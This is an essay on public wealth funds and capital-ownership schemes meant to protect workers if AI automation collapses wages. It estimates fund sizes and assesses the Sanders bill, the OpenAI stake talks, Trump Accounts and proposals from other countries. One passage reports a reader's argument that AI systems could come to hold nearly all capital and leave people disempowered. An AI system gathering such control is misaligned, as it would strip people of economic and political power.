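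Americans own capital much less equally than they earn income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1% own 54% of those shares and the poorer half owns 1%. They suggest that the income Gini might settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

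If the rich go on saving more than others, inequality keeps rising, and a public fund that pays out its returns grows more slowly than private wealth. Suppose a fund owns 20% of all capital and every investment returns 10% a year. The fund pays out 4% of its value each year, while private owners spend only 1% of their capital. After 30 years the fund is nearly six times as large, but its share of all capital has fallen to about 10%. Its beneficiaries could buy far more machine-made goods than before, but they would be less able to compete with the rich for land.

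A fund that held only listed shares would also miss some of the gains. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and they expect it to keep rising. Their main remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, especially large inheritances, and countries would have to coordinate it worldwide. They acknowledge that it would slow growth more than such a tax does today, because growth would then depend directly on how much people saved.

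In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates two of their claims: that the labour share will fall to zero, and that a global tax on capital is then essentially the only way to limit inequality. He found the argument hard to follow because it combines so many questions, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax.

Workers could need a hedge even if neither claim is true. In the simple economy, wages halve even though the labour share falls only to 15%. Full automation also doesn't guarantee a wage collapse, since Trammell and Patel themselves allow that wages could be very high after it. A public fund could keep people out of poverty without a global tax, even if it did little to stop the richest from pulling further ahead.

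Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them false. A reader's comment on the essay challenges the assumption that people will keep owning the capital. The reader argues that AI systems would understand new kinds of assets better than people do, so the human share of capital could fall to roughly zero.

The same reader doubts that ordinary people would keep their political power. Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep it even after their work had lost its value, because technology could spread the ability to cause destruction. But biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and a government that feared its citizens would have reason to control them more tightly. If the reader is right, a fund and a tax would both fail, for much the same reasons that *Gradual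 Disempowerment* gives.

### How large would the fund have to be?

Suppose the United States wanted to pay each of its 270 million adults $20,000 a year after a collapse. That would cost $5.4 trillion a year, close to the earlier estimate of what it would take to replace half of Americans' pay. The fund it would need today is

fund = number of adults × yearly payment ÷ (yearly return × rise in the fund's value)

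With a 4% return and no rise in value, the answer is $135 trillion. The whole American stock market is worth roughly $70 trillion.

| What the collapse does to the fund's value | Fund needed beforehand | Compared with the US stock market |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $135 trillion | 193% |
| Doubles | $67.5 trillion | 96% |
| Triples | $45 trillion | 64% |
| Rises fivefold | $27 trillion | 39% |
| Rises tenfold | $13.5 trillion | 19% |

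Even the $27 trillion fund would take about 27 years to build if a government set aside $500 billion a year and earned 5% after inflation. Buying two-fifths of the American market quickly would push up share prices, so the government would do better to buy shares all over the world.

The government has an advantage over a worker because it needn't sell its shares. Trammell and Patel point out that dividends could rise after automation while share prices fell, because interest rates might rise too. A fund that spent only its dividends could ignore the fall in prices. But for the $27 trillion to be enough, those dividends would have to reach $5.4 trillion a year, or 20% of the original investment.

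Norway has come closest to this scale. Its sovereign wealth fund, which received its first oil money in 1996, is worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $440,000 for each Norwegian adult. Paying out 4% a year would give each adult nearly $18,000 annually, without any fivefold rise. Building the fund took about three decades, very large oil revenues for a small population, and governments willing to leave most of the money unspent.

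### The plans so far

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would create the largest AI fund proposed in Congress. A one-time tax would take half the shares of every company with at least $200 million a year in revenue from AI. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Sanders's Senate office, June 2026) estimates that paying out 5% a year would give every American more than $1,000. On the assumptions in the table, a $7 trillion fund would pay each adult about $1,040 a year today and about $5,200 if its value rose fivefold. The larger payment would replace about an eighth of the $40,000 a year that the 35-year-old would lose.

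The bill was still a proposal in late August, when the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) described it. If it became law, the companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. Critics quoted by The Center Square warned that AI companies would move abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. It could do less about founders who started their companies abroad, or about a start-up that kept its AI revenue just under $200 million to avoid losing half its shares.

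AI companies have suggested something much smaller. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a national wealth fund and taxes on robots. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* describes an OpenAI policy document from the same month that proposed a "Public Wealth Fund", which OpenAI could start by donating shares. President Trump had ordered plans for a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). If OpenAI were worth $3 trillion, that stake would be worth $150 billion. A 4% annual return would pay each American adult $22 a year, or $111 if the stake grew to five times that value.

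One plan would give the shares directly to children. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into a "Trump Account" for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, but will put in nothing for the 35-year-old. The money is invested in American shares. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes discussions within the administration about adding shares in AI companies to these accounts. If the original $1,000 earns 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18.

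Autor and Thompson's version of universal basic capital is more ambitious. Everyone would receive a stake in companies at birth, large enough to provide a meaningful income and some influence over them, though Autor and Thompson don't say how large. This could take the form of a wealth fund that distributes its shares to citizens, publicly backed AI that its users own, or a rule that companies above a certain value must share their equity more widely.

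Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues propose personal savings accounts for a milder future, in which unemployment rises for a while and then mostly falls back. People would build up investments to live on while they retrained. In countries where households already save a lot, the government could let them withdraw perhaps a third of their long-term savings early, but only after it declared a prolonged unemployment crisis. If the 35-year-old put an extra 5% of her pay into such an account and earned 3%, she would have about $74,000 after 15 years. That would replace her salary for 11 months, but it would cover only a seventh of what she would lose if her pay then halved for good.

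Without a subsidy, the accounts would also do little for the poorest workers. In most countries with data, the bottom fifth of households spend more than their income, so they have nothing to put in. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues therefore suggest that governments contribute or offer tax breaks.

*Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls for an "AI Homestead" policy, named after the nineteenth-century law that gave settlers public land. The plan includes training vouchers, insurance against losing a job to automation, and rights to profit from one's personal data. Start-ups with federal support would have to give their workers shares, and owners of large data centres would have to provide cheap computing power to local schools and businesses. The plan has no cost estimate, and cheap computing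 power wouldn't cover a bookkeeper's living expenses. It is better suited to helping people compete while there is still paid work for them.

In *The world needs AI-furlough to save middle classes* (2026), the journalist Izabella Kaminska proposes that a company replacing staff with AI should have to give them dividend-paying shares in proportion to their old salaries. The company would issue new shares, so existing shareholders would bear the cost. If AI that costs $20,000 a year replaced the 35-year-old, her employer's annual profit would rise by $60,000, and dividends that replaced half her pay would take two-thirds of that gain.

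This plan would give shares to people who couldn't afford to buy them, but shares in a worker's own employer would be a poor hedge if she lost her job because the company was failing. The plan would also give nothing to graduates who never get hired, and employers would have a reason to blame layoffs on causes other than AI.

### Paying too much, and selling too soon

A government that bought shares now would pay high prices. The Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026 that American shares were historically expensive compared with profits, and that a handful of large technology companies made up more than 40% of the S&P 500. If today's prices already reflect an expectation that AI will succeed, its success is less likely to raise them fivefold.

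Spreading the purchases over 20 years would avoid buying everything at a peak, but it would leave workers with little cover in the early years. Taking shares as a tax avoids the price problem, because the government pays nothing for them. If the companies' value fell, the public would have no loans to repay, but it would bear half the loss because it would own half the shares. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses, which isn't quite right.

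Another problem with individual stakes is that people may sell them. When Russia privatized its state companies in the early 1990s, it gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares, and many quickly sold theirs for very little. Autor and Thompson want rules to stop the wealthy from buying up everyone's stakes. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might even have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, because after full automation a family that had spent it could hardly earn it back.

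A locked account pays dividends but can't help much in an emergency. If the 35-year-old lost her job three years before the general collapse, she might need the capital while the dividends were still small. Letting people withdraw a limited part of the capital, as Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues suggest, seems a sensible compromise. A state fund avoids the problem because no individual can sell a share of it, though legislators can spend it.

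### Regulating companies that the state owns

A government that owns part of an AI company gains when the company grows, which could make it a worse regulator. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. If a safety rule then cut the company's value by 10%, the government would lose $6 billion. The same fall across all the companies in the $7 trillion fund in Sanders's bill would cost the government $700 billion. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that OpenAI's offer could create this conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* discusses whether Altman hoped the offer would win government contracts or Trump's goodwill.

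A government that taxes profits already gains when companies do well, so the conflict isn't entirely new. It would also be smaller if the government bought a broad fund instead of stakes in a few AI companies. If an AI product caused a wave of fraud or a power shortage, for example, the fund's shares in banks and factories would lose value. The government would then have a financial reason to prevent the damage as well as to help AI companies grow.

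Shareholder votes are harder to deal with. Autor and Thompson think citizens' stakes should include some control over the companies, because otherwise a few large shareholders will make all the decisions. Sanders's bill would give the votes to a seven-member commission with a duty to promote workers' welfare, public safety and the fund's finances, among other goals. In a wage collapse those goals would conflict. If the commission stopped companies from replacing workers, it would save jobs but reduce the dividends that people who had already lost their jobs depended on. A passive fund would avoid that decision, but its owners would have to trust other shareholders to pay them.

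### Countries without AI companies

A country that buys its AI from abroad has few winners to tax. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues add that small countries usually pay more to borrow and find it harder to tax large companies, which can move their profits elsewhere.

The obvious way for a government to hold the hedge is to own foreign shares, and Norway's fund already invests only abroad. Britain instead launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support domestic AI start-ups and reduce its dependence on foreign AI. The fund amounts to less than £10 for each British adult, and it won't replace any lost wages if the start-ups fail.

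Poor countries would have the most difficulty. A country with 50 million adults and a national income of $100 billion would need $1.25 trillion to pay each adult just $1,000 a year from a 4% return. It could reach that sum by buying $250 billion of shares beforehand if they rose fivefold. That is two and a half years of its national income, whereas $27 trillion is less than one year of America's. Trammell and Patel expect such countries to stop catching up with rich ones after full automation, because their large workforces would no longer attract investment. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that their proposals would do nothing for most of the world's workers.

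A country that managed to buy the shares would still depend on the governments of the countries where the companies were based. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine. Few countries will provoke a response on that scale, but a fund that held all its assets in one foreign country would be exposed to that country's politics in a crisis.
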